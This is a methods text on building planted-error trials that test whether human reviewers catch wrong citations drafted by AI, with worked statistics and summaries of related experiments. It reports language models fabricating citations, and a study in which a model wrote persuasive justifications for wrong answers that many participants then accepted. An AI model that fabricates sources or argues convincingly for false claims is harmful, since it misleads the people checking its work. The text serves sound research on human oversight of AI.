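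The most important result for clean items comes from the second sample, where the hand check confirmed 12 of 20 citations that the databases had passed as real. The sample is small and one person did all the hand labelling, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. Still, an experimenter who took clean items straight from a database match could end up with many mistakes in the answer key.

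The effect on the scores is easy to work out. Suppose a share m of the supposedly clean items are wrong, and that the reviewer catches these natural errors as often as she catches planted ones. Then

observed false rejection rate = (1 − m)·f + m·d

Reviewer A, who rejects 75% of wrong citations and 5% of correct ones, would appear to reject 8.5% of correct ones if 9 of the 180 items labelled correct were actually wrong. Her measured d′ would fall from 2.32 to 2.05. Such mislabelling raises the measured false rejection rate by m(d − f), where m is the share of items labelled correct that are actually wrong, d is the share of wrong citations the reviewer rejects, and f is the share of correct ones she rejects. The error is therefore largest for the reviewers who are best at telling wrong citations from correct ones. A perfect reviewer would have a measured false rejection rate of m because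 she would correctly reject every mislabelled item.

Labelling standards can also drift. Naboulsi's labelling model classified 37% of the first 16,500 citations as fabricated and 49% of the next 7,500, although the mix of citations had barely changed. Human labellers may drift too. Mixing clean and planted items in the labelling queue, and relabelling some early items at the end, would expose any drift.

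### One claim, five wrong versions

The next step is to make an incorrect copy of each clean item. For a test of chatbots on chemistry results, *Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) sets out the rule of keeping the verified text and changing exactly one fact. If the wording, tone or length changes too, nobody can tell what the reviewer reacted to.

An example of a claim with no planted error is "Addiction to narcotics was rare among patients in hospital with no history of addiction", with a reference to the 1980 letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

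| Error type | The wrong twin | What the experimenter has to make sure of |
|---|---|---|
| The work does not exist | Same claim, with a reference to an invented 1981 article by invented authors in the same journal | No real work comes close to matching the reference |
| The details are wrong | Same claim, but the reference puts the letter in *The Lancet* | The instructions tell participants whether this counts as wrong |
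| The work does not support the claim | "Addiction to narcotics was rarer among patients in hospital with a low daily dose" | The letter has no results by dose |
| The work supports only a weaker claim | "Addiction to narcotics was rare among patients in general with no history of addiction" | The letter covers hospital patients only |
| The journal has retracted the work | A similar claim, with a source that a journal really did retract | Participants can look up the retraction |

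Small wording choices can decide whether a twin is wrong. In the third row, "rare" has to become "rarer". The letter reported only four cases of addiction among nearly 12,000 patients who had received narcotics. A reviewer could fairly argue that this supports saying that addiction was rare at low doses, but it can't support a comparison between doses.

Invented works also have to be checked to make sure they don't exist. Naboulsi, who needed imaginary works for questions with no right answer, first compared each candidate's title with four databases and rejected it if any title came within three characters. Naboulsi then scored the candidate's similarity in meaning to the five closest search results and rejected it at 0.85 or above, where 1 is identical. In a trial run, this second check caught all 30 near-duplicates. It also rejected three of six pairs that were merely related, but losing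 a few usable inventions is better than using one that turns out to be real.

The test needs a written rule for when a citation with wrong details counts as fabricated. Naboulsi treats a real work with the wrong year or journal as real, but treats a real title attached to another work's authors as fabricated, because no such work exists. An evidence review might well choose a stricter rule. Participants have to be told which rule applies, or they will lose marks for using a different one.

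Retraction is harder to plant than the other errors because editing the sentence can't produce it. It's better to find a paper that a journal has retracted and pair it with a sound paper making a similar claim, though the match will be looser than in the other rows. Forging a retraction notice for a sound paper would spread a false accusation against real scientists.

### Keeping style from giving the answer away

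Even a careful experimenter can accidentally change more than one thing when planting an error. In a pilot, Lavinda asked ChatGPT to evaluate a student's synthesis of adipic acid. In one variant, she lowered the melting point but also described the product as "pure". In another, she cut the volume of peroxide but also added a label giving the amount as one equivalent, which contradicted the new volume. A reader could fault that variant for the contradiction without knowing how much peroxide the reaction needs. She reports both slips and treats a single change as the standard for later studies.

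The likely giveaways in a planted citation error are length, the number of exact figures, hedging words and the format of the reference. Replacing "in hospital" with "in general" removes a condition without changing the word count. Identifiers are harder to match. If every sound reference has a DOI and the invented ones have none, participants will soon look for missing DOIs. Removing all the DOIs solves that, but makes checking slower than in ordinary work.

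If planted errors differ from correct citations in even one surface feature, that difference can give them away. Naboulsi trained a simple model on four surface features of citations, with no information about whether the works existed. The model then compared pairs of answers, one from a raw language model and one from the same language model after further training. It picked the further-trained model's answer 86% of the time, but only 52% of the time, close to chance, when both answers had the same number of citations, so nearly all of the preference came from the count. Before a trial, an experimenter can run a similar check by having a colleague or a simple program guess which items are wrong without seeing the sources. If the guesses beat chance, the items need rewriting, unless the colleague simply knows the subject.

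Dycke and Gurevych dealt with the same worry by making harmless edits as well as damaging ones. They changed active sentences to passive, switched between American and British spelling, added small language errors and moved tables around. These edits were roughly as extensive as the damaging ones, so any extra reaction to the damaging ones would have to come from the faulty reasoning. None of the AI reviewers reacted significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones. The points in the reports before and after the harmless edits overlapped by only 27 to 57%, so without this comparison, someone could easily have mistaken a change in the report for a response to the planted flaw. In a citation trial, the experimenter can reword some clean items without altering their meaning, so that reviewers can't identify the wrong ones by signs of editing.

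### How hard should the errors be?

Litvak's first attempt at a benchmark failed because the errors were too basic. The AI models found them immediately, so he couldn't tell one system from another. He made the errors harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In one paper, he removed the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. On the final set, the best single system caught 71 of the 100 errors and the worst caught 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which were deletions.

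Deleting text makes a planted error harder to find, but it can also make the test unfair. In one of the seven cases, the paper had lost its statements about registering the study in advance and reporting every measure. A careful referee might ask about that, but the remaining text contains no false sentence. A citation reviewer has to accept or reject a specific claim, so a deletion works only if it makes the claim false. Dropping "in hospital" from the opioid claim does this, but one of the citation errors in Zubeldia and colleagues' benchmark probably doesn't. It shortens "the Schechter-like parametric model introduced in" a cited paper to "the parametric model introduced in" it. The new version is less informative but still looks true, so accepting it would hardly count as over-reliance.

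Zubeldia and colleagues graded their errors in three steps. These are examples from their astrophysics papers:

| Severity | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle | A cited rate of 14.3% | 16.5% |
| Clear | A constraint on dark matter that holds "for several leptonic channels" | The same constraint without the condition |
| Blatant | A limit that is the "upper bound" on the energy of cosmic-ray protons | "Lower bound" |

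Each paper had three altered copies, and each copy contained four planted errors, one each in the citations, the numbers, the mathematics and the general text. Across the three copies, each type of error appeared once at each level of severity, except in one paper that had too few equations. Most of the AI reviewers caught more errors as severity rose. But severity is comparable only within a type, so a blatant citation error may be harder to find than a subtle numerical one.

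For human reviewers, severity mixes how hard an error is to find with how much harm it could do, and these are better graded separately. A physicist can catch "lower bound" from memory but would have to open the source to catch "16.5%". The experimenter could grade difficulty by the work required to find the error: reading the item, searching for the title, reading the abstract, or finding a passage in the full text. A separate grade can record how much harm the error would do if it reached the finished review, which helps in deciding how heavily to weight a miss.

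The expected difficulty of each planted error should be recorded before the trial, because it's easy to call an error hard after people have missed it. Lavinda rated the difficulty of five altered chemistry results in advance. When asked for a routine evaluation, ChatGPT caught the two easy errors and the medium one but missed the two hard ones. This matched her predictions, but with one run per error, it is only weak evidence that such predictions work.

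### A second reader, then a pilot

The person who planted an error is a poor judge of it because they already know what is wrong. A second person should check the clean and planted items, mixed together and unlabelled, using only the materials that participants will have. For each wrong item, they should identify the error and the passage that proves it. If they need a subscription or a specialist database that participants lack, the item is unfair. Naboulsi's labelling model ran into this problem in one large recheck. It left 188 citations unresolved, and in at least 45 of those cases a website had blocked access. Supplying the full text of every source removes the problem.

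Dycke and Gurevych used a language model to make their damaging edits, and three postgraduate researchers checked a sample of 92. The researchers judged that 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness and 79% were minimal. If 10% of the planted errors in a citation trial likewise turned out not to be errors, reviewer A's detection rate would appear to be about 68% instead of 75%, because she would rightly accept most of those items.

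The researchers also disagreed with one another about whether an edit damaged the paper. Their agreement was 0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disputes concerned ambiguous changes, such as inserting the word "significant". Discarding every disputed item would leave mostly flagrant errors, so it is better to first reword the item or ask a third person who knows the field better. An item that is still disputed after that should be dropped, because nobody can fairly mark a participant wrong on it.

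Automatic checks play a smaller role. The software that Zubeldia and colleagues used accepted an edit only if the original text appeared exactly once in the file, the new text differed from it, and the citation markers stayed the same. These checks prevent clerical mistakes but can't verify that the new claim is false. Litvak spot-checked the 100 errors without verifying every one by hand, and acknowledges some unease about that.

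A pilot with a few people from the participants' profession will find problems that the builders missed. If several careful people reject the same clean item, experimenters should recheck its label first. Items that everybody or nobody catches don't help distinguish one group of reviewers from another, so experimenters usually want few of them. But removing the easy ones necessarily lowers the detection rate. After this selection, a rate of 60% can be compared with another group's rate on the same items, but it doesn't estimate what share of errors reviewers catch in general.

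### Where the errors come from

Each way of planting errors brings its own bias. Editing by hand gives the most control, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed and why it is wrong. But it is slow, and it produces only the errors the experimenter thinks of. The experimenter may also repeat a few favourite tricks that participants learn to recognise.

Asking a language model for plausible wrong versions is faster. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the model a whole paper, a description of the kind of error they wanted and a fixed format for the answer, and asked for a single edit. They listed 33 kinds of error, which helps against repetition, but the resulting mixture still reflects their list. Dycke and Gurevych, who also used a model, acknowledge that their errors are probably distributed differently from those in real papers. Some of a model's intended errors will also not be errors,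 as their human check showed.

Natural errors from AI drafts don't need to be made realistic, and they are not hard to collect. In Naboulsi's experiments, asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% among models that had been through further training. But somebody has to recognise a natural error before it can be collected, so errors that nobody notices are left out. The collection also depends on how citations are checked. Naboulsi's final labels contained no cases of a real work cited for a claim it doesn't support, so a test built from that collection would leave out the errors that can be found only by reading the source.

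Naturally occurring citation errors don't come with a correct version for comparison. The experimenter can make one by repairing the citation, whereas the usual method starts with a correct citation and adds an error. Repairing natural errors is probably the best method when enough of them are available. When they aren't, the experimenter can create errors that follow the same patterns, with a model suggesting candidates and people checking every one.

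### Consent, deception and removal

Researchers running this kind of trial have to withhold which citations are wrong, but this is milder than lying to participants. They can disclose in the consent form that some citations in the draft are wrong, that they put some of them there on purpose, and that participants will learn which ones when the study ends. This warning may make people check harder than usual, but it lets them agree to the deception in advance. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no workable alternative exists. Researchers should also state in the form who will see individual scores, because an employee who would agree to a research study might object strongly to a performance review.

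Planting errors without reviewers' consent can damage relations with them. In 2021, developers of the Linux operating system learned that researchers at the University of Minnesota had sent them deliberately faulty code, without their consent, to see whether reviewers would catch it. The developers stopped accepting contributions from the university and re-examined its earlier ones, and the researchers withdrew their paper. The researchers had said they never meant the faulty code to reach users, but this did little to repair the relationship.

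Debriefing should cover the individual items as well as the purpose of the study. Someone who accepted the claim that addiction is rare "among patients in general" may remember it as a fact and repeat it to a patient. Each participant should therefore see the wrong version beside the right one, with the passage that shows which is right. Early debriefing is kinder, but participants who have finished may tell those who haven't started about the errors. The psychologists' code allows debriefing no later than the end of data collection and gives participants the right to withdraw their data.

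The simplest way to protect the real review is to plant errors only in a copy. The team locks the real draft, makes the copy for the trial and deletes it afterwards. Some studies can't use a separate copy. If researchers want to know whether co-authors later reverse an acceptance, they may have to leave the error in a working draft for days or weeks. The team then needs to start a register of planted errors before planting the first one.

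Lavinda's list of what to record for each test case is a good basis for the register. It includes the exact text of both versions, a machine-readable record of the difference, the evidence for the correct answer, and who verified it and when. For a working draft, the register also needs each item's permanent number, every file that contains it, its removal date and the name of the person responsible. Two people should hold copies, in case one falls ill before the deadline.

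The team can use the item number to find a planted error even if a reviewer has rephrased the sentence without noticing the fault, which a search for the planted wording could miss. They also have to check the reference list, the evidence tables and any shared library of references, since an invented article can remain there and reappear in the next project. Someone who did not plant the errors should then compare every entry in the register with the final file and sign for it, and the review should not go out until the number removed equals the number planted. The team can't rely on later checks to catch a leftover error, since most of the invented references that Zhao and colleagues traced survived journal publication.

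Participants will probably also find some errors that nobody planted, including a few in items the experimenter had judged error-free. The experimenter should list these separately and send them to the review's authors as soon as the trial allows.

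## How should a trial be set up and analysed?

A reviewer who accepts the opioid claim without its hospital setting has by definition over-relied on the AI, but the AI may have had little to do with her mistake. The missing condition is easy to overlook, and people cited the letter carelessly long before language models existed. To attribute the mistake to the AI, an experimenter has to show that reviewers do better when they don't think an AI chose the citation, or when they are given no citation.

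### Which groups to compare

This takes several groups of reviewers, called arms, with chance deciding who goes into which.

| Arm | What the reviewer gets | What a difference from the AI-label arm would mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | The claim and its citation, described as an AI's work | |
| Colleague label | The same item, described as a colleague's work | Reviewers check an AI's citations differently from a person's |
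| No label | The same item, with nothing about its origin | Mentioning the AI changes how reviewers check |
| Own search | The claim alone, with the task of finding a source or reporting that none supports it | Reviewers let through mistakes that they would not have made themselves |

Suppose reviewers accept 40% of the wrong citations under the AI label and 38% under the colleague label. When reviewers search for themselves, 15% of the same claims end up with a wrong citation. Then the AI label accounts for about 2 of the 40 percentage points, and the ready-made citation accounts for about 23. The other 15 are mistakes that reviewers make even when they search for themselves.

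A medical trial described in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) shows why an own-search arm is useful. Members of the public who used language models to work through clinical scenarios identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, although the models alone scored 94.9%. A control group with only its usual resources did no worse. Without that group, the trial could not have shown whether using the models helped, harmed or made no difference.

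In the own-search arm, reviewers will cite different sources, so someone has to grade their choices without knowing which arm they came from. *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (2025) used blinded adjudicators to compare data that Claude extracted and a person verified with data that people extracted without AI, in six ongoing systematic reviews. This comparison tests the whole workflow, so it can't show how well people catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI made few mistakes, the AI-assisted data could be just as accurate even if the people checking them accepted most of those mistakes.

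The label arms matter because people may be equally trusting of advice from anyone. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave 265 physicians eight chest X-rays with diagnostic advice, of which two pieces were wrong. Human experts had prepared all of it, but some physicians read that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the advice lower under the AI label. Wrong advice made diagnoses much less accurate under either label, and the label itself had no detectable effect on accuracy. With only an AI label, the experiment could easily have passed for evidence of a special weakness for AI. (The estimates are imprecise enough that the label could still have changed the odds of a right diagnosis by a factor of about two.)

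However, the colleague label isn't a neutral baseline. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments, half of which contained a fallacy. Fallacious comments scored 3.35 out of 5 when labelled as written by a human, 2.53 when labelled as written by an AI, and 2.40 with no label. The human label made people more lenient, while the AI label made little difference. Without the no-label group, the study would have shown a gap between the two labels but not which label caused it.

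Experimenters also need to keep the wording the same under every label. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) varied the label and the style of advice separately, and both affected the ratings. People rated the same AI-style advice 0.47 standard deviations better overall with an expert label than with none. Under an AI label, they found expert-style advice more readable and less misleading than AI-style advice. Comparing a real AI draft with a colleague's real draft would mix the effects of label and style. Using the same text throughout makes some labels false, which experimenters have to disclose in the debriefing.

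### Every claim in both versions

If the wrong items are about opioids and the clean ones are about physiotherapy, reviewers may reject more of the wrong ones because they distrust opioid research. Counterbalancing removes this problem by showing some reviewers a correct version of each claim and others a wrong version. Nahar and colleagues built pairs of sets from the same 32 articles, and each article with a fallacious comment in one set had a sound comment in the other.

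In one study, half of the comments were fallacious, so two versions of each set were enough to present every comment in both a correct and a fallacious form. A batch with fewer errors needs more versions. If 10 of 100 claims are to be wrong, the experimenter can make ten lists of the same 100 claims. Claims 1 to 10 are wrong in the first list, claims 11 to 20 in the second, and so on. Every claim is then wrong in one list and correct in nine. Each arm uses all ten lists equally often, and no reviewer sees both versions of a claim.

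Reviewers can also switch between arms. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction* (Saldanha, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes a planned trial of this kind for systematic reviewers. Each of 24 pairs would extract data from six articles, two by each of three methods. In one method, both people would extract the data independently. In the other two, one person would extract the data and a more experienced one would verify it, with or without software that links each answer to its place in the article. Three pairs would share each set of six articles and use a different method from one another on each article, so that neither an easy article nor a skilled pair could favour one method.

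Having each participant see every condition is riskier when the conditions are labels. Gaube and colleagues showed each physician only one label because seeing both might have led them to adjust their ratings to fit their views about AI. *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026) combines the two designs. Each participant had correct, wrong or no source labels throughout, but saw every style of advice, with the styles rotated across the scenarios.

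### One decision or two

In a one-stage protocol, the reviewer sees the claim with its citation and decides. In a two-stage protocol, which RAIR and RSR require, she gives her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Comparing the arms of a one-stage trial can show how much the AI influenced a group, but not whether an individual reviewer followed the AI or would have agreed with it anyway.

Asking reviewers for a judgement before they see the AI's answer may change what they do next. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 people judged the guilt of defendants from witness statements, either before or after seeing an AI's assessment. When the AI was wrong, 66.2% of those who had not yet seen its answer judged correctly, compared with 36.8% of those who had. That gap shows the harm done by wrong advice, but not whether judging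 first protects people, because those who judged first had yet to see the AI's answer. Once they had seen it, 43.2% of them were right, compared with 34.2% at the same step among those who saw it from the start. The 95% interval for this 9-point difference runs from about 6 points worse to 25 points better, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable benefit. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases each, found almost no difference at the same step (31.3% and 29.5% were right on all three cases with wrong advice).

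Earlier studies found that people who decide before seeing an AI's advice are less likely to follow it when it is wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) did not find this when the AI explained why its choice was better than the participant's own. The effect of deciding first probably depends on how the AI then responds.

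The protocol should match the work the trial is meant to represent. Some evidence reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. For *Acceptance and Commitment Therapy for Children, Adolescents, and Young Adults With Cancer*, a systematic review, two people extracted all the data before consulting the AI's output. When an AI drafts the text and its citations, a one-stage protocol is the realistic choice. Having reviewers read each source and write down its findings before they see the claim would create a first stage, but it would also force them to open every source, and the trial is meant to measure, in part, whether they do so unprompted. If that procedure is of interest, a separate arm can test it.

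### Instructions, pay and order

Apart from the label, reviewers in all arms that check citations need the same instructions, including the same warning about planted errors and the same rule for wrong details. They should also be told the same thing about who will see their decisions, because even a remark about record-keeping can affect the results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study, wrong AI results misled radiologists less when the radiologists believed the results would be deleted than when they believed the results would be kept in the patient's file.

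Pay can change the detection rate without changing anyone's skill. Reviewer A, for example, has a d′ of 2.32 and might check a set in which one citation in ten is wrong. If she earns a bonus for each right decision, she would earn most with a threshold that catches 58% of the wrong citations and rejects 2% of the correct ones. If a missed error costs her ten times as much as a false rejection, the best threshold catches 89% of the wrong citations and rejects 13% of the correct ones. A flat fee, such as the $250 that Saldanha and colleagues planned to pay on completion, gives her a reason to finish quickly. The bonus should therefore weight misses against false rejections as the review team does, and the experimenter should tell participants the weighting.

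The order of the items affects how much reviewers trust the AI by the time they meet an error. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which an AI's first ten mammogram readings were all correct, to establish its credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. That is a reasonable way to study radiologists who have come to trust a system, but the results may not apply to people who are new to it. In the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, the AI's only error always came in the last of three cases, so its effect can't be separated from that of fatigue or practice. Randomising the order for each reviewer avoids this problem. To study how trust grows, an experimenter can randomly assign some reviewers to an error-free start and others to see errors from the beginning.

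Seeing errors may also change the effect of a label. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* reused the materials of Gaube and colleagues but showed physicians only correct advice. This time physicians were more accurate when the advice was labelled as AI, and their ratings showed no convincing bias against AI. The samples also differed, so the absence of errors is only one possible reason for the different results.

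### Who stays in the analysis

The analysis should include participants who never opened a source, even if they seem not to have taken the task seriously, because accepting citations without opening the source is the behaviour the trial is meant to measure. Suppose each arm has 30 reviewers, and those who open sources catch 80% of the planted errors while those who don't catch 10%. If 12 reviewers open nothing under the AI label and 4 open nothing under the colleague label, the catch rates are 52% and 71%. Dropping those reviewers would make both rates 80% and hide the difference.

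| | AI label | Colleague label |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, all 30 reviewers | 52% | 71% |
| Detection rate, only those who opened sources | 80% | 80% |

The AI label reduced detection by 19 points because it led eight more people to skip the sources. Dropping those people would make the effect disappear. The main analysis should therefore include everyone in the arm they were randomly assigned to, regardless of what they did. Blanchard and colleagues recommend measuring scepticism, attempted verification, successful verification and reliance separately. Opening a source is evidence of attempted verification, so the trial should report the share of reviewers who do it.

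Rules about speed can have the same effect. Nahar and colleagues used a recruitment platform's controls to reject exceptionally fast submissions. This is common in online studies because some participants click at random or use bots. In a citation trial, though, the fastest participants may be those who accept everything unread. It's safer to screen for bots and inattention before assigning people to arms. Attention checks during the task can also change behaviour. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment on advice from one or more AIs, required participants to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted, to make sure they read its advice carefully. Asking participants in a citation trial which passage supports the claim would similarly send them to the source.

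An experimenter can safely leave out someone who withdrew before learning their arm, or remove an item from every arm if a person who hasn't seen the results finds a mistake in its answer key. Dropouts are harder to handle. Saldanha and colleagues planned to replace people who had not finished after five weekly reminders. This completes the schedule but favours persistent reviewers. In a citation trial, the experimenter can keep a dropout's decisions and count the untouched items as accepted, since an unchecked citation would normally stay in the draft. A second analysis without the untouched items would show how much this assumption affects the results.

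Analyses of selected participants can still usefully supplement the main analysis. Nahar and colleagues repeated their main analysis with only the people who correctly recalled their source label, and the result held.

### How many reviewers?

Reviewer A caught 15 of 20 planted errors, but 20 is a small sample. For an observed share p of n items, Wilson's method gives a 95% interval of

[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

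If a reviewer catches 15 of 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval (Wilson) for their catch rate is about 53% to 89%. For a reviewer who catches 8 of the 20, it is about 22% to 61%.

To compare two arms, the experimenter first chooses the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose the detection rate is 75% in one arm and 60% in the other, and the trial should have an 80% chance (80% power) of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If all decisions are independent, the number of decisions on wrong items needed in each arm is

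n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.75 × 0.25 + 0.60 × 0.40] / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 149

Decisions by the same reviewer aren't independent, however, because some reviewers tend to catch more errors than others. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in decisions that comes from differences between reviewers. If each reviewer judges m wrong items, the required number of decisions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, known as the design effect. With 10 wrong items each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and the trial needs about 283 decisions, or 29 reviewers, per arm.

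| Wrong items per reviewer | Decisions on wrong items per arm | Reviewers per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 209 | 42 |
| 10 | 283 | 29 |
| 20 | 432 | 22 |
| 40 | 731 | 19 |

Adding items to each reviewer's batch reduces the number of reviewers needed, but by less each time. With ρ = 0.1, the trial needs at least 15 reviewers per arm however many items each one checks. With ρ = 0.3 and 10 wrong items per reviewer, it needs 56 per arm. A pilot or an earlier trial can supply a rough value for ρ. Reviewers also spend time on correct citations. If one citation in ten is wrong, a reviewer has to check 100 to see 10 wrong ones, which takes five hours at three minutes each.

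Small differences take many more reviewers to detect. Distinguishing 75% from 70% would take about 238 reviewers per arm, with 10 wrong items each and ρ = 0.1. The difference between an AI label and a colleague label could easily be that small, so if a trial with 29 reviewers per arm finds no effect of the label, there could still be one. Such a trial should report the interval for the difference, so that readers can see which effects remain possible.

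If each reviewer works under both conditions, differences in reviewers' general carefulness cancel out. The number of decisions needed per condition is then multiplied by 1 − ρ, which reduces it from 149 to about 134. Fourteen reviewers can supply these by each judging 10 wrong items under each condition. This reduction assumes that the condition affects all reviewers equally and that working under one condition doesn't change how they work under the other.

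### Reviewers differ, and so do items

The sample-size formula allows for differences between reviewers but not between planted errors. Suppose that detection rates for individual errors vary with a standard deviation of 20 points, and that each arm gets its own ten errors. Chance could then produce a difference of up to about 17 points between the arms (the 95% range), even with thousands of reviewers. Giving both arms the same ten errors removes that problem, but the label may matter more for some errors than for others. If its effect varies with a standard deviation of 15 points, the average effect over ten errors is uncertain by about 9 points either way. The ten counterbalanced lists reduce this to about 3 points, because each of the 100 claims is wrong in one of the lists.

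A statistical model can account for both sources of variation with random effects, which treat the reviewers and the items as samples from larger populations. For an AI-label arm and a no-label arm, the model could be

z(probability of rejection) = a + b·wrong + g·AI + h·(wrong × AI) + reviewer effect + item effect

"Wrong" is 1 for a wrong item and 0 for a correct one, and "AI" is 1 under the AI label and 0 without a label. Because z is the same function as in the formula for d′, b is the d′ of a typical reviewer without a label, and h is the change in d′ with the label. The change in readiness to reject correct items with the label is g. If the label makes people reject more of everything, g is positive and h is close to zero. The model should also let b vary between reviewers, since some read sources better than others, and let the effect of the label vary between items.

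Without the item effect, the analysis treats the planted errors as the only ones of interest, and the results will look more certain than they are. Gaube and colleagues included a random effect for physicians but none for cases, although some X-rays were much harder than others, so their findings are firmer for the eight X-rays they used than for X-rays in general. Nahar and colleagues included random effects for participants, comments and stimulus sets.

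### What to preregister

Experimenters have many choices to make in such a trial, and anyone who makes them after seeing the results can steer the answer, even without meaning to. Before recruiting, the team should deposit a dated plan in a public registry. It should state:

- the main comparison, such as the AI label against no label, and the smallest difference that would matter;
- the main outcome, with the detection rate and the false rejection rate reported together, and the weight of a miss;
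- the answer key, the rule for wrong details, and the procedure for correcting the key;
- the method of assigning reviewers to arms and lists, and the order of items;
- the full instructions and the rule for pay;
- the number of reviewers, the assumed intraclass correlation, and the point at which recruitment stops;
- every reason for excluding a person or an item, and the treatment of unfinished batches;
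- the statistical model, with a simpler one in reserve in case the software can't fit it;
- any separate analyses, for example by type of error or by experience.

Registries usually let a team keep a plan private until a set date. The team should use that option for the answer key, since a participant who found it online could score perfectly without opening any sources.

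## How often do reviewers catch planted errors?

Detection rates in published experiments range from about a quarter to about four fifths, depending on who is checking and what they check against. These figures come from related tasks, in which members of the public checked facts that an AI had extracted from articles, doctors received wrong advice, and referees read manuscripts to which researchers had deliberately added errors. None of the experiments tested professional evidence reviewers on planted citation errors.

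### Checking extracted facts against an article

The experiment closest to citation checking is by Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They had a language model fill in five facts about each of three popular articles on threatened animal research, much as a review team might do for an evidence table. The facts were the study's location, the digital technology used, the threats to the animal, the main finding and the recommended actions. All 15 answers were correct. To create errors, the team asked the same model for plausible but wrong answers, and a team member edited these to match the correct ones in format and level of detail.

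One article reported that nest predation on the capercaillie, a large grouse, fell from 53% to 22% after researchers in Scotland left out carrion for predators. In the wrong version of this main finding, breeding success rose by 35% and sightings of predators fell by 70%. The wrong location was Alberta, Canada. These errors are cruder than the wrong versions of the opioid claim, some of which differ from the original by only a few words.

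The 162 participants were adults in the United States who signed up online for a flat hourly rate. Each judged 15 answers, about 30% of them wrong, and knew that an AI had produced them. Chance decided what they could check the answers against, with 54 people in each group:

- The full-text group could open the whole article and search it.
- The passage group saw the three paragraphs that a search program ranked closest in wording to the answer.
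- The explanation group saw a paragraph in which a language model explained the answer, and had no access to the article.

The first three rows of the table are the study's own averages. The other four follow from them by arithmetic.

| | Full text | Passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer (correct decisions only) | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
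| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Detection rate, d | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| False rejection rate, f | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Response bias, c | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.2 |

Accuracy differed little with what people checked against. The three groups were within five points of one another, and the differences could be chance (p = 0.08). But the explanation group accepted far more answers than the others, and d and f can be calculated from acceptance and accuracy together.

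Write A for accuracy, P for the share of answers accepted and q for the share that are wrong. Correct acceptances count towards both A and P. Correct rejections, q·d, count only towards A, and missed errors, q·(1 − d), count only towards P. Subtracting P from A therefore leaves q·(2d − 1), which gives

d = 1/2 + (A − P)/(2q)

Adding A and P instead gives

f = 1 − (A + P − q)/(2(1 − q))

For the full-text group, d = 0.5 + (0.857 − 0.715)/0.6 = 0.74, and f = 1 − (0.857 + 0.715 − 0.30)/1.4 = 0.09.

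Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on the wrong answers alone, and the results agree with these derived rates. The explanation group scored 1.18 standard deviations below the full-text group and 1.78 below the passage group. The derived gaps of 33 and 40 points match those values if individual detection rates have a standard deviation of roughly 23 to 28 points. That is plausible because each person saw only four or five wrong answers, so chance alone would produce a spread of over 20 points. With 54 people in a group, each derived detection rate is uncertain by about 7 points either way, so the difference between the full-text and passage groups could be chance, but the explanation group's drop is much too large for that.

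The explanation group caught far fewer errors than the full-text group, but its accuracy was only 4.9 points lower. Its miss rate was 33 percentage points higher on the wrong answers, which made up 30% of the total, and this lowered its accuracy by 10 points relative to the full-text group. It also rejected fewer correct answers, which offset 5 of those points. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and each group's d and f had stayed the same, the explanation group would have been more accurate (92% versus 89%), even though it would still have missed six in ten errors.

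### Did the explanations make people worse judges?

On these figures, the explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers. Discrimination (d′) is similar in all three groups, but the threshold for rejecting an answer (c) is much higher in the explanation group. If that group had rejected 9% of the correct answers, as the full-text group did, it would have caught about 69% of the wrong ones under the signal detection model. Response bias therefore accounts for about 29 points of the 33-percentage-point gap in wrong answers caught between the two groups.

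That split depends on q. No participant can have seen exactly 30% wrong answers, because 30% of 15 is 4.5, and when the false rejection rate is near zero, small changes have a large effect on d′. If four of the 15 answers had been wrong, d′ would be about 1.5 in the explanation group and still close to 2.0 in the other two. Response bias would then account for about 20 points of a 37-point gap in detection, and poorer discrimination would account for the rest. The explanation group's detection rate would hardly change (39% instead of 40%).

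The way the team produced the explanations matters more. They gave the model the article and asked it to justify each answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes the model instead explained why an answer was wrong, and the team kept those explanations. The team told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Someone who believed this and followed every explanation would accept all the correct answers and reject only the wrong ones that the model did not defend. The group did nearly the same. Its 40% detection rate may therefore depend as much on how often the model departed from its instructions as on how carefully people read.

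The experiment is good evidence that people will follow a one-sided explanation when they have no other information. It can't show what they would do if they could also read the source, as people checking citations usually can.

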